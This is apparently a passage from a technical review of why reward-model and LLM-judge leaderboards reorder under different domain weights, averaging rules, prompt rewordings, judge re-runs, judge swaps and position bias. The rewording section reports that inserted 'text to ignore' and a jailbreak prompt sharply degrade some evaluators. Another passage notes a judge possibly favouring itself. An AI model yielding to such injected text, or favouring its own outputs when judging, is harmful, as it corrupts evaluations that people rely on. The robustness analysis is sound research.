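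The judges on MT-Bench fall between these cases. If overall agreement is about two thirds, as the kappa values suggest, 2,391 comparisons give kappa a standard error of about 1.5 points. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the comparisons cover only 80 questions. The judges in 5th to 17th place all lie within 3.5 points of one another, so either Llama 3.3 70B or Minimax M2.7 could easily have come 10th. Because these scores are so close, the exact number of places that each judge moved between the benchmarks is mostly due to chance. On JudgeBench, however, Minimax M2.7 leads Llama 3.3 70B by 43 points, several times what chance could produce, so the two do differ in how well they judge correctness.

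The evidence is weaker for the two Skywork models that swap places on RMGAP. The 2.5-point lead in picking the best response is about as large as chance could plausibly produce if the 1,097 tasks are the independent units. The lead would be more convincing if each of the four prompts per task were counted separately. The 5.7-point gap on RewardBench 2 is more reliable, although nearly half of it comes from the small instruction-following domain.

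Some changes in rank may come from how the evaluators ran a model, rather than from chance or a real difference in what the benchmarks measure. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found an example in a dataset of everyday moral judgments. With their standard prompt, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the strongest reward models, preferred the acceptable action in only 39.4% of properly matched pairs, which is worse than random guessing. When they added an instruction that explained the task, it did so in 99.6%.

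QRM-Gemma-2-27B may be a similar case. It picks the best of four responses well on RewardBench 2 but does little better than chance on human preferences, which is odd. The RewardBench 2 scores in Skywork's table match those of Malik and colleagues to the decimal for all seven older models that both list, including this one. Skywork may have copied these scores from the leaderboard and run the other benchmarks itself, perhaps with a set-up that did not suit this model. Running the model on all seven benchmarks with its developer's own code would show whether this is right. Without this model, the correlation between RewardBench and JudgeBench rises from 0.47 to 0.63, but the correlation with PPE Preference rises only from 0.16 to 0.28.

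## Changing the subset, weights or format within one benchmark

Scoring choices can reorder models without changing any verdict. Rewording the test items or changing a judge's prompt can also change the verdicts.

### Weighting the domains of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2's overall score is the unweighted average of six domain scores, although the largest domain has almost five times as many prompts as the smallest. The table compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM judge, with the scalar model QRM-Gemma-2-27B.

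| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 78.5 | −3.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 61.9 | 37.2 | +24.7 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 70.0 | +19.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 95.8 | −7.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 80.5 | 95.4 | −14.9 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | 81.1 | 83.2 | −2.1 |
| Plain average of the domains | | 79.5 | 76.7 | +2.8 |
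| Average weighted by prompts | 1,865 | 80.4 | 83.0 | −2.6 |

Gemini leads on the published score. If each domain counts in proportion to its prompts instead, Gemini's score is

$$\frac{475(75.5)+160(61.9)+183(89.8)+450(88.1)+495(80.5)+102(81.1)}{1865}=80.4$$

and the same sum for QRM-Gemma-2-27B gives 83.0, which reverses the order. Gemini's two large leads are in instruction following and math. These domains make up a third of the plain average but contain only 18% of the prompts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini's lead in instruction following and its deficit in Focus are both more than four times their standard errors.

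Malik and colleagues list the domain scores of 21 leading models. When all these scores are weighted by the number of prompts in each domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 5th to 14th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7th to 20th, while the top three models keep their places.

A typical Ties prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated correct answers. The score is therefore not a share of prompts, although multiplying it by 102 treats it as one. Leaving Ties out gives the same reversal, with Gemini ahead 79.2 to 75.4 on the plain average and behind 80.4 to 83.0 when weighted by prompts.

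Malik and colleagues justify the Ties rule by arguing that in RLHF, a policy should gain more from becoming correct than from switching between equally correct answers, which would only make its responses less varied. In their description of the scoring, they give no reason for weighting the domains equally. One argument for equal weights is that the domain sizes partly reflect filtering. The researchers began with about 3,000 prompts, and in factuality they discarded around 30% of the items because two language models disagreed about the labels. The number of prompts left in a domain is therefore a poor guide to how much the domain matters. A developer whose users mostly ask factual questions would still have good reason to use different weights.

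### Averaging categories or pairs on JudgeBench

Statisticians call the plain average of category scores a macro average, and the share of all items answered correctly a micro average. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs but only 42 coding pairs, so the two can differ noticeably. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report macro averages for their V2 reward models and for several reasoning models used as judges, including OpenAI's o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort. Their percentages convert into whole numbers of correct pairs:

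| Model | Knowledge (of 154) | Reasoning (of 98) | Math (of 56) | Coding (of 42) | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 104 | 88 | 49 | 42 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 123 | 77 | 50 | 36 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 96 | 85 | 48 | 39 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 118 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 80.0 | 78.6 |

Under the micro average, each Skywork model overtakes the o3-mini setting listed just above it. This happens because the o3-mini settings have their largest lead in coding, which makes up a quarter of the macro average but only 12% of the pairs, while the Skywork models have theirs in knowledge, which makes up 44% of the pairs. The new order at the top is not reliable, because a difference of three correct pairs (286 against 283) could easily be due to chance. The macro lead of o3-mini (high) is not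 very secure either. With its perfect coding score, it gets six more coding pairs right than the Skywork model, which adds 3.6 points to its macro average.

Tan and colleagues, who built JudgeBench, randomly removed some knowledge, reasoning and math questions to make the categories more equal in size. If the categories had been exactly equal, the average over all questions would have matched the average of the category scores.

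### Why weights and the pool of models can change the order

Suppose that one model leads another by d_k points in domain k, and that domain k has weight w_k. Its overall lead is then

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

If every d_k is positive, D is positive whatever the weights. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in all six domains of RewardBench 2, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. But if each model scores higher in at least one domain, the weights determine which ranks higher overall. For example, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a judge in second place on RewardBench 2, beats the leader in factuality and Ties. It would come first if Ties counted for about a third of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally.

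Equal weights do not give each domain equal influence on the ranking. Safety and instruction following each have a weight of one sixth, but instruction following separates the 21 models much more. Its scores range from 35.0 to 66.3, a spread of 31.3 points, while safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9, a spread of 8.8 points.

One way to even out this influence is to rescale each domain so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. But the result depends on which other models are in the comparison. After rescaling across the 21 models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.6 points. Malik and colleagues also trained a much weaker reward model from Tulu 8B SFT, with an overall score of 63.5. Adding this model puts Gemini ahead by 4.1 points. Rescaling divides each d_k by the domain's range, so a wider range in effect gives the domain less weight. The weak model scores only 81.1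 in Safety and 71.3 in Focus, which widens the range in both domains and shrinks QRM-Gemma-2-27B's advantage in them.

Averaging each model's rank across domains has a similar problem. With only Gemini and QRM-Gemma-2-27B in the pool, QRM-Gemma-2-27B wins four of the six domains and has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If we add the judges LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Gemini moves ahead, 3.50 against 3.67. In instruction following, math and safety, all three added models score between the original two, which pushes QRM-Gemma-2-27B down three places in two of these domains and Gemini down three places in the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, a third candidate can sometimes change the order of the other two under any method that uses only the order within each domain,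 respects unanimous results and does not simply follow one domain.

A plain average of accuracies, such as the one RewardBench 2 uses for five of its domains, avoids the problem because each model's score depends only on its own answers. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hardt's argument that general language model leaderboards covering many tasks have this instability, and that adding weak models can reorder them.

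### Easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench

RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard conditions depend on which response has the fancier style. Liu and colleagues, who designed RM-Bench, report how often FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 preferred the correct response on the chat prompts, as a percentage for each of the nine style comparisons.

| Style of correct response | Incorrect one concise | Incorrect one detailed | Incorrect one detailed with Markdown |
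|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 (normal) | 3.8 (hard) | 2.2 (hard) |
| Detailed | 99.5 (easy) | 66.1 (normal) | 49.7 (hard) |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0 (easy) | 80.3 (easy) | 66.7 (normal) |

The model averages 93.3% on the easy cells, 72.1% on the normal ones and 18.6% on the hard ones. Its overall chat score of 61.3% does not show these differences.

The models' rankings can be almost opposite under different conditions. Skywork's researchers published the three scores for nine earlier reward models, shown here with ranks in brackets.

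| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 (3) | 80.0 (1) | 54.0 (5) | 75.4 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 (2) | 76.5 (2) | 47.8 (7) | 72.2 (2) |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4 (8) | 74.2 (4=) | 62.8 (1) | 72.1 (3) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 (5) | 73.2 (6) | 56.9 (2) | 71.3 (4) |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 92.4 (1) | 75.2 (3) | 45.5 (8) | 71.0 (5) |
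| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 (6) | 71.4 (9) | 56.1 (3) | 69.5 (6) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4 (7) | 71.5 (8) | 55.8 (4) | 69.2 (7) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 (4) | 71.9 (7) | 42.1 (9) | 67.6 (8) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 (9) | 74.2 (4=) | 49.3 (6) | 64.7 (9) |

LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 ranks first on easy comparisons and eighth on hard ones, while Internlm2-20b-reward does the reverse. Spearman's rho between the easy and hard scores is −0.57. Nine models are too few for this to be statistically significant, but the correlation is stronger (−0.81) among the 20 leading models in the original RM-Bench paper.

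The design helps to explain the negative correlation. A reward model that adds a bonus for detail and formatting gives it to the correct response in easy comparisons and the incorrect one in hard comparisons, so a larger bonus raises the easy score and lowers the hard one. Selection probably exaggerates the correlation in the list of 20, because a model with a low easy score needs a high hard score to have one of the best averages.

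A model can score high on hard comparisons because it prefers plainer responses, not because it ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct seems to have this preference, since it ranks first of the 20 models on hard comparisons (69.4) and last on easy ones (57.5). A model with no style preference should score about the same in all three conditions.

The scores by condition also help explain why Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell on RM-Bench after its update. The RM-Bench paper reports 89.0 on easy, 74.7 on normal and 46.6 on hard comparisons for the first version. Skywork's table reports 70.5, 74.2 and 49.3 for the updated version. Almost all of the decline came from the easy comparisons, and the score on the hard ones rose slightly.

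The exact rankings on hard comparisons may not be very stable. Internlm2-20b-reward scores 62.8 on these comparisons in Skywork's table but 50.7 in the RM-Bench paper, where Nemotron-340B-Reward beats it. A revised test set or a different set-up could explain the gap.

RM-Bench's average also gives its four subject areas equal weight, and a different model leads each area in the original table. Internlm2-7b-reward is best in math but tenth overall. If the areas were weighted by number of prompts, it would rank third, because math has the most prompts.

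RM-Bench compares reward models with the policies trained on them using hard accuracy for math and safety and normal accuracy for code, instead of relying on the overall average. According to the paper, correctness is crucial in math and safety and responses are expected to vary in style, while language models tend to write code answers in a consistent style. A developer choosing a reward model can also treat these conditions as separate measurements.

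### Rewording the test items

A reward model that responds to meaning should prefer the same response after the prompt and responses are reworded. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the original RewardBench with 28 kinds of change. Some insert the text into fixed templates, for example by adding quotation marks. Others imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases written by a language model, repeated translation between English and Spanish, and typing errors. The rest target code, math or safety. The paper tested seven scalar models and three LLM judges that had placed near the top of RewardBench.

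The table shows accuracy before and after four of the changes for six of the scalar models. A model's starting accuracy differs between changes because each change applies to a different set of items. The "text to ignore" change inserts the correct response before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it.

| Model | Paraphrase | Typing errors | Text to ignore | Swapped math format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
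| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91 → 75 | 91 → 87 | 91 → 82 | 95 → 73 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90 → 76 | 90 → 84 | 92 → 64 | 93 → 80 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 88 → 80 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 94 → 95 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85 → 73 | 85 → 84 | 87 → 44 | 98 → 91 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83 → 68 | 83 → 66 | 79 → 64 | 91 → 71 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75 → 65 | 75 → 81 | 71 → 68 | 55 → 53 |

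Paraphrasing lowers every model's accuracy by 8 to 16 points. It also reverses the order of the top three models, moving Internlm2-20b-reward from third to first, while the order of the three weakest stays the same. Internlm2-20b-reward's lead after paraphrasing is four to five points, several times the standard error.

Other changes cause larger shifts. Inserting text that the model is meant to ignore lowers the score of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B by 43 points and that of QRM-Llama3.1-8B by only 3. Across all seven scalar models, the rankings before and after this change are almost uncorrelated (rho about 0.1). Among the LLM judges, one jailbreak prompt lowers the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B on safety items from 91% to 8%, while Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B falls only from 92% to 89%. Adding quotation marks has almost no effect.

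All of RewardBench's correct math responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and all the incorrect ones put it under a heading that reads "Answer". Because of this flaw, a model could learn to prefer the box without checking the mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 lost 22 points, while Internlm2-20b-reward lost none.

Wu and colleagues report that the scalar model that ranked first before a change lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This count overstates how much the ranking changes, because the leading models start with such similar scores. Adding a random Twitter handle lowers Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 92% to 90%, which is enough to lose first place to a model on 91%.

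Two of the models may also have been run incorrectly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 starts at only 79% on the full set, although its leaderboard score is 94.3. The different weighting of items in RewardBench is unlikely to explain such a large gap. QRM-Llama3.1-8B becomes more accurate when its input contains typing errors, which also suggests a faulty baseline. The reversal among the top three under paraphrasing does not depend on either model.

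In the same paper, Wu and colleagues found cleaner evidence of rank reversals by training three reward models from the same starting model and human ratings. The first had standard training, and the second also trained on paraphrased responses. The third had an added penalty proportional to (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², where ỹ is a paraphrase of response y, to teach it to score both versions similarly. On RewardBench's original Chat items, the three scored 93.6%, 93.0% and 90.5%. On the transformed items the order reversed, with scores of 78.3%, 80.8% and 82.6%. The same complete reversal occurred in Chat Hard and Reasoning. In Safety the standard model stayed ahead, and the researchers suggest that this is because the training data did not specifically cover safety.

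Wu and colleagues count changes in preference rather than in score because few rewordings preserve meaning and quality exactly. For example, quotation marks around both responses might justify lower scores, but they affect the responses equally and so should not change which one is preferred. This argument is weaker for paraphrases, since a language model could introduce an error into only one response. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable.

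### Rating prompts, ranking prompts and ties

Evaluators using an LLM judge also have to choose how to prompt it. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried a ranking prompt (pick the best of four responses) and a rating prompt (score each response out of 10), and published each judge's better result.

Choosing the better of two results gives judges a small advantage over scalar models. If a judge is equally good with both prompts and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the higher score will exceed the true score by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, on average. The overall score of a strong judge has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gain could be up to 0.6 points. It is probably smaller because both prompts use the same test items, so their errors are related. Still, subtracting 0.6 points would move Claude Opus 4 from joint 9th to 11th. If a judge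 is better with one prompt, choosing that prompt can raise its score by more, but a developer can also use the better prompt in practice.

The rating prompt also requires a choice about how to score ties. A judge gets half a point when the correct response ties with one other for the top mark, 0.33 in a three-way tie and 0.25 in a four-way tie. Breaking ties at random would give the same scores on average. A judge that gave every response a 7 would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing. If ties counted as wrong, that judge would score zero, and judges that use only a few different marks would fall in the ranking.

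JudgeBench is stricter, giving a judge no credit for a pair if it declares a tie in both orders or picks a different response when the order is reversed. Suppose judge A is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and wrong in both on 40%, while judge B is right in both on 55%, wrong in both on 25% and inconsistent on 20%. JudgeBench would rank A first, 60 to 55. If each order counted as a separate trial, B would get half credit for its inconsistent pairs and rank first, 65 to 60. Tan and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that a judge with inconsistent verdicts is guessing or cannot reliably tell the responses apart. The rule suits a developer who will act only on consistent verdicts, but half credit is a better guide for one who plans to ask the judge once per pair, in a random order.

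Malik and colleagues say that the best way to prompt a judge is still an open question, and smaller details of a prompt may matter too. Su and colleagues tested language models on exam questions, with a few worked examples in each prompt. They tried 30 different characters to separate the examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A suitable choice of character could put any of these models first. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@" sign, although its standard deviation across the 30 characters was 8.8 points.

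These figures may not carry over to judging, and many judge prompts contain no worked examples. But LLM judges are the same kind of model, so a ranking based on one prompt could depend on similar details. Su and colleagues used the same prompt format for every model to get a consistent comparison rather than the best score for each. Malik and colleagues did the opposite for their judges.

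## Re-running and replacing LLM judges

LLM judges appear in two kinds of ranking. Norman and colleagues ranked the judges themselves by how well their verdicts matched reference labels. Leaderboards such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 use a judge to compare other models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, then rank the models by win rate. If the judge's verdicts change between runs, or someone replaces the judge, the ranking can change even though the models' answers are the same.

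### Ten runs of the same judge

Developers usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how well this works. Ten models answered every prompt once on Arena-Hard (500 prompts), AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and MT-Bench. Four judges then evaluated the same answers ten times each. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

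The flip rate in this study is the chance that two runs disagree about the same comparison. Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. If the judge prefers the candidate's answer in a of the ten runs and the baseline's in the others, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{a(10-a)}{45}$$

A comparison's flip rate is 20% when one run differs from the rest and 56% when the runs split evenly. Ayyagari averages this rate over all comparisons, including the majority where the verdict never changes. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once in 12.5% of comparisons, and the flip rate within that group was 39.6%. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of 4.9%.

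| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

On MT-Bench the judges score each answer out of ten, so the last column shows how often two runs disagree about which of two models did better on a question, or whether they tied. All the true rates could be higher, because Ayyagari did not switch off caching and the cloud platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of a new one. Caching could also explain part of Haiku's apparent steadiness. The study does not establish why the verdicts change. One possible cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations.

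The flips changed the leaderboard much less. On both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, each judge's top model stayed the same between runs, and no candidate went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five were also the same in all ten runs on both benchmarks.

A short calculation shows why. If every verdict is a win or a loss and the average flip rate is f, a win rate over n prompts varies between runs with a standard deviation of about

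$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

For Gemini on Arena-Hard this is 0.7 percentage points. Models several points apart will almost always keep their order, but nearly tied models may not. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs.

The Claude judges changed their top sets more often. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 had a different top three in 51% to 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on how one breaks an exact tie, and Sonnet 4.6 had a different top five in 53%. Ayyagari attributes this to the Sonnet judges being noisier, but their flip rates on Arena-Hard are about the same as Gemini's or lower. Even Haiku, which almost never flips, changed its top five in at least 36% of the pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. The gap between models at the cut-off seems to matter more than the judge's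 noise.

### Neighbours that a stable judge cannot separate

A leaderboard's order also depends on which prompts are in the benchmark. To measure this, Ayyagari repeatedly drew a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, took one judge run for each prompt, and recalculated the win rates. The ten models form nine neighbouring pairs, and Ayyagari counted a pair as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 draws.

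The table shows how many of the nine were indistinguishable when only the prompts varied, when only the judge runs varied, and when both did.

| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Judge runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
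| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The "prompts only" column shows the results for a perfectly stable judge, which on Arena-Hard would still leave five to seven of the nine pairs unresolved. Adding the judge's own noise raises the count in only one of the seven rows. This fits the small share of the error that comes from the judge. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the standard error with 500 prompts is about 2.2 points. Re-running the judge would contribute 0.7 points on its own, which is about a tenth of the variance because the errors combine as squares. The exact counts depend on the ten models, and there would be fewer unresolved pairs if the models differed more in quality.

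### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge reorders models more than re-running the same judge. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge averaged 0.90 to 0.98, but it was 0.64 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 and 0.42 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6. Without ties, the share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. At a tau of 0.64, the two judges order about 18% of pairs differently, or 8 of the 45 pairs among ten models. At 0.42, they order about 29% differently, or 13 pairs.

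Part of this disagreement may arise because a length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how much they penalize unfinished answers. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where tau between judges was 0.87 to 0.96.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one would expect to hold, such as a company's flagship model beating its cheapest one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. The seven failures are of different kinds:

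- Every judge that tested them consistently contradicted two of the orderings, so the expectation itself may have been wrong.
- Two more failed because one judge wavered between runs, although its majority verdict agreed with the expectation.
- Ayyagari puts the remaining three down to disagreement between judges. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 against the older Opus 4.1, the three Claude judges favoured the newer model in five, four and four of their ten runs, which looks more like a near-tie.

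That leaves two clear disagreements. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in every run, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher in every run. Self-preference would explain this, but so might the truncated answers.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges evaluate 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each of which already had a visitor's vote. They ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared these rankings with the one based on the votes. They also ran 500 of the comparisons three times to check the judges' consistency.

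| Judge | Same verdict all three times | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs in opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.17 | 15 |

The less consistent judges also agree less with the voters, but random noise, which more verdicts would average out, is not the main reason. Han and Kim drew samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots and checked whether each judge reliably picked the chatbot that voters preferred. Of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, GPT-6 Luna failed on 16, Opus 5.5 on eight and Haiku on one.

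These results show that a developer could get very different leaderboards from two current judges given the same prompt and the same answers. This doesn't mean Luna is a bad judge in general. It ran with its reasoning switched off, and the votes measure what visitors liked, which may differ from what was correct.

### Changing the judge's instructions

A judge's verdicts can also change when a developer rewrites its instructions. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so measuring this effect requires a comparison with re-runs under the same instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) made this comparison on the 500 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 judged fixed answers from two models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, under eight sets of instructions. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, loss or tie.

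Three runs with the default instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between runs. Of the 105 that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the changes cancelled out.

Yorke estimated the effect of new instructions by taking the share of outcomes that differed from the default and subtracting the average share that changed when each set-up was re-run. With instructions to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default. Re-runs changed 21.2% of outcomes under the default and 19.3% under the new instructions. The average is 20.2%, so the new instructions changed 6.7 percentage points more than re-running did.

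| Change to the default instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ | Average re-run rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 |
| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 |

The third change had by far the largest effect. It also removed several other instructions, including one to correct mistakes in the answers, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Most of the outcomes that differed became ties. This version of the judge was much more repeatable than the default, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a re-run, but there is no evidence that it was more accurate.

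Changing the judge had a similar effect to rewriting the instructions. In single runs from an earlier part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes.

Yorke's re-run rate is well above Ayyagari's, probably for several reasons. Yorke chose two models with almost equal scores, so many comparisons were close. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, and a tie in one order with a slight preference in the other counts as a win.

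Small changes in score can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke placed the three default runs among Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models ranked near it were within about two points. The other models' results stayed fixed in this test, and re-running them too would probably move the ranks more.

The cancelling does not help anyone who uses single verdicts, for example as training labels for a reward model. One coding prompt included three worked examples for checking the answers. The default judge gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three over one that passed them all. It reversed that verdict when Yorke repeated the run three months later.

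### How many repeats one verdict needs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 questions, at temperature 1, which allows much more randomness. On average, 13.6% of the trials disagreed with the majority verdict. Yagubyan also calls this a flip rate, but it is a different measure from Ayyagari's. If a judge picks one answer in 86% of trials, Yagubyan's rate is 14%, while two random trials disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced Yagubyan's rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

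At temperature 1, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials on average. On the 15 least stable questions, even 15 trials reached only 90%. Both answers to each question were good, so judges would probably need fewer trials for more typical pairs.

Yagubyan argues that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run, enough to reverse the ranking of models whose scores differ by up to ten points. This overstates the risk, because the errors partly cancel. If trials are independent and ties are rare, a 13.6% rate of wrong outcomes gives the win rate a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points.

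A second prompt template, meant to be equivalent to the first, changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 trials, and Yagubyan did not rerun the first template for comparison, so some of the five may be close cases that would have changed even with the same template.

### Position bias

When a judge favours whichever answer comes first, the order of presentation can affect the ranking. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of cases for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

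Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. This is weak evidence of position bias, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers labelled first and may have preferred its own writing. The paper also describes randomising the order between trials, which should have cancelled a pure position effect.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that this removes the unfair advantage but leaves a side effect. Let D be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. After averaging, the judge's response to a small difference in quality shrinks by a factor of about

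$$1 - D^2$$

A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its averaged verdicts respond only 36% as strongly as they would without the bias. They should still favour the better answer on average, but less clearly, so noise is more likely to decide the order.

Position bias can also distort a ranking that combines several judges, because some methods give less weight to judges that respond weakly to quality. Liu and colleagues reanalysed verdicts from 20 judges on MT-Bench. A standard model that ignored position ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding a position term for each judge reversed the two, and all six candidates then ranked in the same order as in human votes. On three of the four datasets studied, the correction also changed which three judges looked weakest.

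Position effects do not always damage a ranking this much. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges rank texts by how easy students would find them. The order in which two texts were presented changed the verdict mainly when the texts were close in difficulty, and a judge's overall inconsistency poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts. Mistakes about close pairs move a text only a short way up or down the ranking.

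Changes in a judge's scores matter more when the aim is to pick a single winner, as in best-of-N selection. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored answers with a written rubric, and reordering the items within it changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for the judge with the least position bias, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### What re-runs do to a judge's own score

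Re-run noise also affects rankings of the judges. Norman and colleagues calculated each judge's agreement score from a single verdict per item. A judge might flip 5% of its verdicts between runs, about the rate Ayyagari found for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench, its accuracy would then vary between runs by up to 0.3 points, or about 0.5 points of kappa if chance agreement is one third. The difference in kappa between two such judges would vary by about 0.7 points. Neighbouring judges in Norman and colleagues' ranking are 0.6 points apart on average, so a second run could easily swap many of them.

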